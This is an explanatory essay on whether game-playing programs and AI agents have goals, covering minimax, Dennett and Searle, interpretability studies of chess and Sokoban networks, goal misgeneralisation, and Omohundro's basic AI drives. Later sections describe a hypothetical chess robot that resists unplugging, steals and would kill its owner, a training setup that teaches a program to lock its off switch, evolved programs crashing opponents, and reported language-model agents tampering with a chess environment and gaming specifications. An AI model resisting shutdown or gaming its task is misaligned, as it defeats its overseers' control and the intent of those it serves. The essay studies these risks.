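Suppose a program chooses one of three moves, its opponent replies, and the game ends. The final score is the program's points minus the opponent's. Using minimax, the program picks the move whose lowest possible score is highest.

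| Program's move | Final scores after the two replies | Lowest | Reversed scores | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 or 6 | 2 | −2 or −6 | −6 |
| B | 9 or −4 | −4 | −9 or 4 | −9 |
| C | −1 or −3 | −3 | 1 or 3 | 1 |

With the original scores, the program plays move A and wins by two points. Move B could win by nine, but the opponent would choose the reply that makes the program lose by four.

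Now an engineer adds a minus sign to the line of code that reports the final score, which reverses the score for both players. The program plays C and loses by one point. Its opponent is also playing to lose, so it picks the reply that wins by one point instead of three. The engineer set the program's objective in the line she changed, without touching the search, which works as well for losing as it did for winning.

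In a program that learns, the objective is harder to find. If a programmer reversed the final scores in AlphaZero's rules engine, the search would score finished games the new way, but the network would still suggest moves and evaluate unfinished positions the old way until it was retrained. The Hex network that lost every game of Misère Hex had a similar problem, because training had spread the old objective through its weights and changing a single sign could not reverse it.

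The fact that someone else set a program's goal doesn't show that the goal isn't the program's own. People don't choose to feel hungry, but the goal of eating is still theirs. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees, including goal-directedness, planning and learning. They are willing to call a robot vacuum cleaner a low-level agent. They also note that people specify the end goals of most current AI systems, while humans and other natural agents can revise their end goals as well as their plans. The minimax program can't revise its end goal, because nothing in it can change the minus sign.

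### Dennett's case for saying that it wants to win

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. One could follow the electricity through its circuits, follow the steps of its program, or treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win, and work out the best move. He called the last method the *intentional stance*, and pointed out that it was the only practical one for the best chess computers. If an opponent leaves a queen where one of Deep Blue's pawns can safely take it, anyone who knows chess can predict the capture without knowing anything about the machine's 480 chips.

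Dennett went further and argued that having beliefs and desires simply means being reliably predictable in this way. On his view, a machine can want something without containing a sentence that says so. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he recalled a programmer's complaint about a rival's chess program: "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, and Dennett thought it was true, although no part of the program stated such a rule.

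One objection is that this view attributes desires too easily. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, and correctly predict that it will. Dennett answered that we could already predict this without mentioning desires, whereas by describing a chess computer this way we learn something we could hardly work out otherwise.

### Searle's case against

John Searle, another philosopher, argued that running a program isn't enough to give a computer beliefs or desires. He made this argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), using the example of a man who follows rules for answering questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't understand. In a 1999 book review, he adapted the example to chess. A man who doesn't know how to play chess sits in a locked room. People pass him symbols that represent chess positions, and he looks up each one in a rulebook and passes back the symbols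 it prescribes. To people outside, the room plays chess well, but the man doesn't know there is a game, so he can't want to win it. Searle argued that a chess computer understands no more than the man does.

Searle accepted that we talk as if machines want things. But we can also talk as if water flowing downhill is looking for the easiest way to the bottom, and nobody thinks the water wants anything.

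A common reply, which Dennett supported, is that the man is only one part of the system, like one of Deep Blue's chips. If anything wants to win, it is the whole room, including the rulebook. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know he was playing chess. Dennett thought this answer persuades us only because we imagine far simpler processing than a real program would need.

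Searle and Dennett also disagreed about where purposes come from. Searle held that a machine's symbols have meaning only because people give them meaning. Dennett replied in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) that natural selection gave us our purposes in much the same way, and that this doesn't make them less real.

Searle's argument seems stronger against understanding than against goals. The man in the room shows that a system can play chess without knowing what chess is, but a system may not need to understand an outcome to pursue it. Chai and Railton give the example of a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system but can swim towards light and find a place on a reef to settle.

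Under Dennett's test, a chess program has only a very limited desire to win. A person who wants to win at chess may practise, look up her opponent's past games and object if someone knocks over the board. Saying that Deep Blue wants to win predicts only its moves. Dennett made a similar point about a simple thermostat, which has so few connections to the world that the same device could control the water level in a tank. We therefore have little reason to say that its beliefs are about heat.

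### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Dennett and Searle argued mainly about programs that people had written line by line. Nobody writes the steps a trained network uses to get from a position to a move, so researchers have to look for them.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero. They turned off the program's usual search to see whether the network looks ahead by itself, and used about 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve and a weaker one could not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Without the rook move, giving up the knight would be a blunder.

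The network keeps a list of numbers for each of the board's 64 squares and updates these lists in each of its 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and again on a slightly altered position in which it preferred a different move. They then copied one square's numbers from the altered run into the original run and measured how much this reduced the network's probability of choosing the right move.

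In the middle layers, the square where the player's *next* move would land, such as h4 in the example, mattered a great deal. Copying its numbers in layer 10 was equivalent, on average, to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most influential other square, excluding the first move's own square and the square they had altered, the equivalent average cut was only from 50 to about 37 per cent.

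They also found a connection that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. It is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, yet in more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had at least as large an effect as cutting a probability from 50 to 18 per cent. A probe similar to those that found chess concepts in AlphaZero predicted the later move's square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained network.

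These experiments followed one line of play per puzzle. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found weak signs that the network looks as far ahead as the player's fourth move, counting the one it is about to make. He also found that it considers alternatives. When he disrupted the squares involved in one of two promising lines, the network often switched to the other.

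Both studies used difficult puzzles, so they don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. But they are good evidence that it sometimes does, and that the look-ahead affects its choice of move.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked targets. A careless push can leave a box permanently stuck against a wall, so planning helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a search or a built-in model of the rules.

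Their probes could predict, for each square, whether the network would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the researchers made the network stand still for five steps at the start, which gave it more time to compute.

They then edited the routes. They designed levels with a short and a long route to the solution, and the network normally took the short one. They added the pattern that their probes had identified with "never going here" to the numbers for squares on the short route. They also added the pattern for moving along the long route at its start.

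| What they redirected | Took the long way after the edit | After a similar edit with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover edits to each of the network's three layers. Changing the network's information about its future moves changes what it does, so the network uses that information rather than just containing it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in another Sokoban network. That network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can take over.

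### Why look-ahead is not yet a desire

Look-ahead gives a system something like a belief about what will happen after a move. The system also needs something that plays the role of a desire by making it favour one outcome over another.

The Sokoban edits changed the network's route but not its aim. Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the network still solved the puzzle by getting the boxes onto their targets. Nobody has shown which part of the network makes it favour that outcome, or changed that part to make it favour another. In the minimax program, the engineer changed the favoured outcome with one minus sign. Minimax is the simplest of the programs, yet it comes closest to the structure of beliefs and desires, because an engineer can change its objective without changing its knowledge of the game.

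Later work on Leela shows that its network can find a winning move and not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified which move the network favoured after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Nearly half ended in checkmate. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found was still working in these puzzles. The network also estimates who is winning, and in 97 per cent of the puzzles it rated the player's chances higher after the winning move than after the move it chose.

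The winning moves in these puzzles were mostly sacrifices, which the network usually replaced with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its choice of move, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

If looking ahead amounted to wanting to win, Leela should have played the wins it found. A person who sees a brilliant sacrifice and loses their nerve can still want to win, because they have a competing desire not to look foolish or not to lose. Leela's caution looks more like a habit that is sensible in most games and persists in positions where it fails. The same training procedure, applied to these puzzles, would have put about 93 per cent of the weight on the winning move. The complete program, with its search turned on, finds these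 wins if it has enough time.

### The coin at the end of the level

A network's behaviour can also be organised around something other than its reward. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past monsters and lava to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on many different levels, rewarding them only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the character still dodged the monsters and jumped the lava, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

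Training makes actions more likely if they tend to lead to reward. "Get the coin" and "go right" led to the same reward in every training level, so the reward favoured neither. Going right is probably easier to learn, since it doesn't require recognising a coin. The reward could not correct the mistake at test time because the weights no longer changed.

Langosco and colleagues call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*. The network's skills carry over to the new levels, but it uses them to reach the wrong place. The Breakout players, by contrast, mostly just played badly when the game changed.

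To test whether the network was heading for the end wall or simply going right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The character reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. The network also has a second output, which learns during training to estimate how much reward is still to come. That estimate was highest just before the wall and hardly changed when a coin was visible. So one part of the network had learned to go right and another had learned to value being at the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin, which makes it hard to say what the network as a whole wanted.

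Other researchers have repeated the result. In *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, only slightly more than the 56 per cent in which a player would get it just by passing through. More varied training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), networks trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could get it wherever it was.

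Langosco and colleagues found a similar effect in a maze game that rewarded the player only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the network still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Keys were useful only for opening chests, but the network behaved as if they were valuable in themselves.

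All these substitute goals were features of the game, such as a direction, a place or an object. Langosco and colleagues also say their results do not show that the networks had learned to search for ways to reach a goal. A habit of going right is enough to explain the CoinRun result.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Dennett's idea suggests a way to measure goals, which is to ask how much better we can predict a system's behaviour if we assume that it has one. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a formula. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose that getting the cheese is worth U = 1 and missing it is worth U = −1. A mouse that pursues the cheese with some degree of reliability, β, should choose each action with probability

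m(action) = exp(β × U(action)) / (sum of the same expression over all actions).

If β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably it goes for the cheese. The measure compares these predictions with random guessing among k possible actions:

goal-directedness = average of [ln m(action) − ln(1/k)], using the β that predicts best.

If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is ln 2, because m is then 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. Its score is

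0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. The same formula can score other mice.

| Mouse | Cheese equally likely on either side | Cheese always on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
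| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left behaves like the CoinRun network. If the cheese is always on the left, the measure can't distinguish this mouse from one that is after the cheese. The two mice behave differently only when someone moves the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a true goal might be one that keeps predicting behaviour when circumstances change.

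A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the maximum score, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. The minimax program with reversed scores would likewise count as highly goal-directed towards winning. MacDermott and colleagues point out that giving a negative score to any system that does worse than chance can fix this.

The choice of what to measure is harder to fix. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its supposed goal is simply to take those actions. A system can also get a low score because nobody thought to test for its actual goal.

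Langosco and colleagues used a related measure, which compares how well two hypotheses explain a path through a small grid. The first is that the system is heading for a particular square, and the second is that it is following fixed responses without a goal. When they moved the target, one simulated player kept going to the old location, and the measure gave a probability of 0.9999 that this player had a goal. For a player that got stuck when they changed its starting point, the probability was 0.07.

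These measures concern goals shown in behaviour, so we can't tell from a high score whether a plan, a habit or a desire produced the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying a network's internal workings may eventually do better. They tested their measure only on a grid of 40 squares, and they warn that it may be impractical to calculate for much larger problems.

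## Could a game-playing program come to want something outside its game?

The networks that ran past the coin or hoarded keys had learned goals their designers didn't intend, but those goals were still inside the game. A bigger worry is that a program built to play a game might start to pursue things outside it, such as money or its own survival. This worry is older than AlphaGo, and its best-known version is about a chess-playing machine.

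### The chess robot and its plug

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro introduced the idea in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers took great care, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and gather resources at other people's expense. Nobody would have to program these tendencies, because they would follow from the goal of playing chess.

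Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, works through the case of a robot that values only winning as many games as possible against good players. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the robot can win ten games a day for the next 100 days, but there is an even chance that its owner will unplug it before it starts. If it does nothing about this, it can expect

0.5 × 1,000 = 500 wins.

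If it spends the first day guarding the plug and cuts the risk to one in ten, it can expect

0.9 × 990 = 891 wins.

A robot that chooses whatever leads to the most wins will therefore try to stop people from unplugging it, though it values its survival only as a way to play more chess. For the same reason, it would want money for chess books and tutors, and might rob banks to get it. It would resist an engineer who tried to make it value draughts as well, since it would then play less chess. If it expected its owner to keep trying to unplug it, it might even kill him, because nothing in its goal counts against murder.

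Omohundro (2016) complains in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that people keep dismissing this argument as anthropomorphism. He replies that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies and bacteria, with a few odd exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off.

Omohundro's reasoning works for the robot he describes, but he assumes a lot about it. The robot knows that it is a machine with a plug, can predict what its owner will do, can act in the room as well as on the board, and cares about games that haven't started yet. What a system can know and do makes a large difference, even if he is right in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) that it doesn't matter whether the system is built from neural networks, logic or anything else.

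The robot's ultimate goal also never changes. It wants to win at chess, and it wants everything else only as a means to that.

### Agents that nobody set out to build

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different possibility, that a system might become an agent, or produce one, without anyone intending it. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2019) quotes his warning against allowing "agent-like purposive behavior to emerge spontaneously and haphazardly" from powerful search processes. Bostrom thought it might be better to build agents on purpose.

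"Search" here means any process that goes through many candidates and keeps those that meet some criterion. A chess program searches through moves, simulated evolution searches through whole programs, and training searches through possible sets of weights. A search for programs that perform well might find one that pursues goals of its own.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that powerful software need not be an agent. *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, quotes his argument. His main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A tool like this calculates the best action and shows it to a person, whereas an agent would carry it out. Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to describe such a tool as wanting anything. His examples also include the chess program Rybka,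 and any chess program can display its best move instead of playing it.

Whether a chess program shows a move or plays it seems to matter little, since someone could connect Rybka's display to a robot arm without changing its search. What the program searches for matters more. The reading group's notes compare a tool that searches for a plan that would produce many paper clips with one that searches for something to say to a person that would lead to many paper clips. The second tool might find a persuasive lie, because it chooses its words for their effect on the listener. Similarly, a chess program could search for moves that win under the rules or for outputs that lead to a win in the match record, and only the second search has any use for a trick outside the rules.

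### Jebari and Lundborg's argument about AlphaZero

Jebari and Lundborg argue that a specialised agent such as AlphaZero can't turn itself into a general one. They use an account of action in which an agent needs both beliefs and desires to act. They compare beliefs to a map and desires to destinations, so a better map can't by itself provide a destination.

They define desiring something as being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. This doesn't require any feelings. Like Dennett, they attribute a desire wherever doing so helps predict behaviour, so even a thermostat can have one. Their argument has four premises:

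1. *An agent can learn new beliefs by itself.* Someone who thinks it is raining can look out of the window and find out.
2. *New desires come only from existing desires or from an outside influence.* Looking out of the window can't tell anyone whether to want rain. A programmer or natural selection can supply a desire from outside.
3. *A general agent needs productive desires.* A desire is more productive the more widely it can guide behaviour. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, when the rabbit finds some salad, its hunger leads it to want the salad.
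4. *Unproductive desires can't produce productive ones.* AlphaZero's desire to reach a winning position can lead to a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3. The desire to move that pawn can't lead back to a desire to win.

If all four are true, a specialised agent will stay specialised until something outside it intervenes. Jebari and Lundborg contrast AlphaZero with a machine that wants to make as many paper clips as possible. That machine might come to want to beat AlphaZero at chess if it believed that winning would get it more paper clips, but AlphaZero could never come to want paper clips, however good it became at chess.

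They say AlphaZero wants to arrange pieces on a digital board into a winning position, which is narrower than wanting to win chess matches. A program that wanted to win matches, and knew enough about the world, would try to persuade people to play against it.

### Testing the premises

One critic objected to how Jebari and Lundborg use the word "intelligence". The critic argued that if it means the ability to satisfy one's own desires, a rock that wanted to behave like a rock would be superintelligent. The critic also thought it misleading to attribute desires to thermostats and robot vacuum cleaners, since we can say what people designed them to do instead. Both points are fair, but neither affects the argument much, because even if AlphaZero has no desires, we can ask whether it could acquire one.

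The fourth premise has a more serious problem. Omohundro's robot looks like a counterexample, because it starts with a goal about chess and ends up wanting money, which is useful almost everywhere. Jebari and Lundborg could answer that the chess goal was productive all along, because it could lead to wanting money and so guide behaviour in many situations. But that would make the premise true by definition, since any desire that led to a wider one would count as already productive.

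The argument then depends on whether AlphaZero's desire is the unproductive kind. AlphaZero never tries to talk people into a game, but this doesn't settle the question, because it has no beliefs about people and no way to speak to them. It would behave the same way even if it did want to win matches.

Jebari and Lundborg imagine Iron Ore AI, a machine with a broad desire to turn iron ore into pig iron but very little knowledge of the world. Its designers take it for a specialised system. As it learns more, it discovers ore under towns, plans to remove the towns, and prepares for the residents' resistance. Jebari and Lundborg think nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake, but they leave the full argument for another occasion. Until someone makes that argument, a system's narrow behaviour so far is weak evidence that its desires are narrow, and one has to look at how it was built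 and trained.

### Does training count as an outside influence?

The same critic also raised the hardest objection to the second premise. If desires come only from earlier desires or from outside, AlphaZero's first desire needs a source. Its network started with random weights and no tendency to play for a win, and it gained that tendency through training. The tendency didn't come from an earlier desire, so the premise holds only if training counts as an outside influence.

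Jebari and Lundborg seem to accept this. They remark that a program trained to avoid losing at chess would need someone to reprogram its training objective before it could learn Tetris. In the abstract of the journal version, *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020), they specify that the process they rule out is self-improvement, and they allow that people could create a general agent.

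Self-play makes the boundary between the network and its training less obvious, because the network generates its own training games. People still set the rules and the reward, so it seems reasonable to call training an outside influence on the network. But one could equally treat the network and its training procedure as a single system that improves itself. Whether the program can gain new goals depends partly on whether one counts the training procedure as part of it.

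| What counts as the agent | Could it gain a new goal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's trained chess network | No | Its weights no longer change |
| The network together with its chess training | Only goals within chess, such as protecting the king | The training rewards nothing else |
| A network together with training on many tasks | Possibly | Training may strengthen habits that help across many tasks |

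If training doesn't count as part of the agent, the second premise holds but offers little reassurance. A network with fixed weights can't develop new lasting desires, but it can't learn new lasting beliefs either, so desires and beliefs don't differ in this respect. If training does count as part of the agent, the premise is false, because a system can then acquire a desire that it didn't derive from an earlier one.

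A training run meant to produce a narrow player could conceivably produce something broader. Bostrom had a similar worry about what a powerful search might produce. Jebari and Lundborg treat the accidental creation of a general agent as a separate scenario, which they consider unlikely but don't try to rule out.

The first and third of the four premises are the most plausible, although the third is close to a definition. The conclusion about AlphaZero also seems right, but AlphaZero's design is better evidence for it than any general rule about desires.

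### Why AlphaZero can't resist being switched off

Omohundro's robot protects its plug because it can foresee someone pulling it. None of the 119 input planes of AlphaZero's chess network can represent a power switch or a person near it. The search looks ahead by applying chess moves, and no sequence of chess moves leads to a state in which the program has been switched off. AlphaZero therefore cannot predict that anyone will switch it off.

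Even if AlphaZero had this information, it couldn't use it, because no chess move can stop someone from unplugging it. It also has no reason to try, because its score covers only the current game, whereas Omohundro's robot adds up its wins over a lifetime. If someone cuts the power during a training game, the game has no result. Unless the engineers decide otherwise, it drops out of the training data, so training can't teach the network that interruptions are bad.

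More training would not change this. It can make AlphaZero better at choosing among the same chess moves, but it only adjusts the network's weights and adds no inputs or outputs.

### What would have to change

An engineer could make AlphaZero more like Omohundro's robot, and it's useful to consider the changes one at a time.

First, she could widen its inputs by adding a plane filled with ones whenever someone is reaching for the switch. If reaching for the switch never affects the result of a game, training will not teach the network to use the new plane. If she also counts interrupted games as losses, the network can learn that a hand near the switch makes a loss more likely, but it can respond only with chess moves. It might learn to win sooner, because with a 0.1 per cent chance of interruption at each move, a win that takes ten more moves will be completed 99 per cent of the time, and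 one that takes sixty only 94 per cent.

Next, she could widen its actions by letting it use a turn to lock the switch. Suppose she trains this version against a fixed opponent of equal strength and interrupts one game in ten unless the switch is locked. Ignoring draws, losing a turn reduces its chance of winning a completed game from 50 to 47 per cent.

| How she treats interrupted games | Win rate without locking | Win rate with locking |
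|---|---|---|
| Counts them as losses | 45% | 47% |
| Leaves them out | 50% | 47% |

If interrupted games count as losses, training will favour locking the switch, even though nobody has told the program to value staying on. If interrupted games are left out, locking the switch wastes a turn, and training will discourage it. Whether the program learns to lock the switch therefore depends on the actions available to it and on a scoring decision that might seem like a minor detail.

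Calling this a desire to survive would be generous, because the program may have learned only that a certain opening move works well. The engineer has also made the switch part of the game.

Access to the physical world would not be enough either. Jebari and Lundborg consider an automatic lawn mower that learns that sticks get in its way and decides to remove the tree that drops them. They answer that people read too much into such machines. A robot vacuum cleaner that seems to be trying to clean the room may be following instructions closer to "move about at random, and turn when you bump into something". A machine with such instructions acts in the physical world without forming any plan about it.

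Training across many tasks is the change most likely to matter, because it can make the same behaviour useful repeatedly. In an example from the physicist Max Tegmark, a computer controls a character in a maze who must save sheep without being killed by a wolf. Tegmark describes the computer as learning to preserve itself. Jebari and Lundborg reply that it has learned only which sequence of moves scores best, and would not avoid a different predator.

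That is doubtful as a general claim, though it may be true of a program trained on a single maze. The CoinRun network, which trained on many levels, kept avoiding hazards even when it missed the coin. Training on varied levels can produce a more general habit of keeping the character alive, rather than a memorised route.

A network trained on thousands of games might learn, in nearly all of them, to survive, gather supplies and avoid being trapped. To try to survive outside the game, it would still have to connect its character's death with someone switching off the computer, and ordinary games give it no reason to. A language model's training text, however, includes a lot about computers and the people who run them.

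### Winning by crashing the opponent

A program can also affect things outside its game without wanting anything outside it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman and colleagues, collects stories of simulated evolution producing results that surprised the researchers. One comes from an AI class Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. The students' programs competed at a version of noughts and crosses in which players need five in a row on an infinitely large board.

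One program encoded its moves in a way that let it choose squares extremely far away. Evolution, which here means keeping and varying the programs that win, favored opening with such a move because it won many games. The opponents expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

An opponent that stores the board as a square grid needs 10¹² squares to include a mark a million squares away both horizontally and vertically. At one byte per square, that is a terabyte, far more memory than a student's computer had in 1997.

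Programs that made distant moves won more often, so evolution kept them. The program didn't need to know how its rivals stored the board, or anything about memory or computers, though someone watching the match might think it had deliberately sabotaged them. Against an opponent that stored only a list of occupied squares, a distant move would have wasted a turn.

Lehman and colleagues describe other cases in which evolution exploited faults in a simulation. In one, simulated creatures shrank to a few cells because the simulator advanced time in larger steps when they were that small. Lehman and colleagues point out that such exploits can help researchers find errors in their software.

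The crashing trick worked because evolution selected programs by who won the match, and a crash counted as a win for the other player. AlphaZero's training is less vulnerable to this trick because a rules engine determines the result from the position on the board. But AlphaZero would still exploit errors in the rules engine. If a bug counted stalemate, normally a draw, as a win for the player with no legal moves, self-play would reward AlphaZero for getting itself stalemated, and it would learn to do so.

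Omohundro noticed a related risk for his robot. If its designers set its goal as maximizing a count of wins stored in its memory, the robot would do better to increase that number directly than to play chess. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. In practice, though, a program has to get its score from some measurement, and the measurement can be wrong.

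### A new desire or a wider range of means?

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Palisade Research in which language-model agents with access to a computer interfered with a chess environment when researchers told them to win. Unlike the evolved noughts-and-crosses program, such an agent can have information about the software around the game, and it can do much more than make legal moves.

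The simplest explanation is that the agent used a wider range of means to pursue the goal it had been given. A chess player who bribes an arbiter may have no desire that an honest player lacks. Both want to win, but the honest player also has other desires, such as playing fairly, that rule out bribery. On this explanation, the agent's behaviour shows that some restraint was missing or too weak. This fits Omohundro's definition of a drive as a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it.

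A language-model agent told to win at chess would still be a different kind of system from AlphaZero. In Jebari and Lundborg's terms, the instruction to win can become a productive desire, because the agent can combine it with knowledge of many subjects and act on it in many ways. The desire comes from outside, but the instruction does not specify all the steps. Such an agent could also represent being switched off and might be able to influence whether that happens, so Omohundro's argument applies to it much more directly than to AlphaZero. However, Omohundro's robot has a motive to protect itself because it cares about future games, and interfering with one chess game is no evidence that the agent cares about them.

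The other explanation is that training gave the agent a more general tendency to get the best score by any available method, and the instruction to win only triggered it. That would be closer to a new desire, since the tendency would also show up in tasks unrelated to chess. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines specification gaming, which means meeting the stated terms of a task in a way its designers didn't intend, across a range of tasks. The study found that training models to reason by reinforcement, which rewards successful attempts, substantially increased specification gaming, and that models did it more often when they put more effort into reasoning.

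Both explanations could explain that result. Training may have rewarded exploits, which then carried over to new tasks, or it may have taught a style of reasoning that finds more ways to reach any goal. The researchers couldn't tell how much each contributed, because they had no access to the companies' training environments.

One could try to separate the two explanations by telling the agent that only a game played by the rules counts. If it then stops interfering, it had probably interfered in order to do what it thought people had asked. If it continues, the instruction to win can't be the whole explanation, and it becomes more plausible that training has given the agent an aim of its own.
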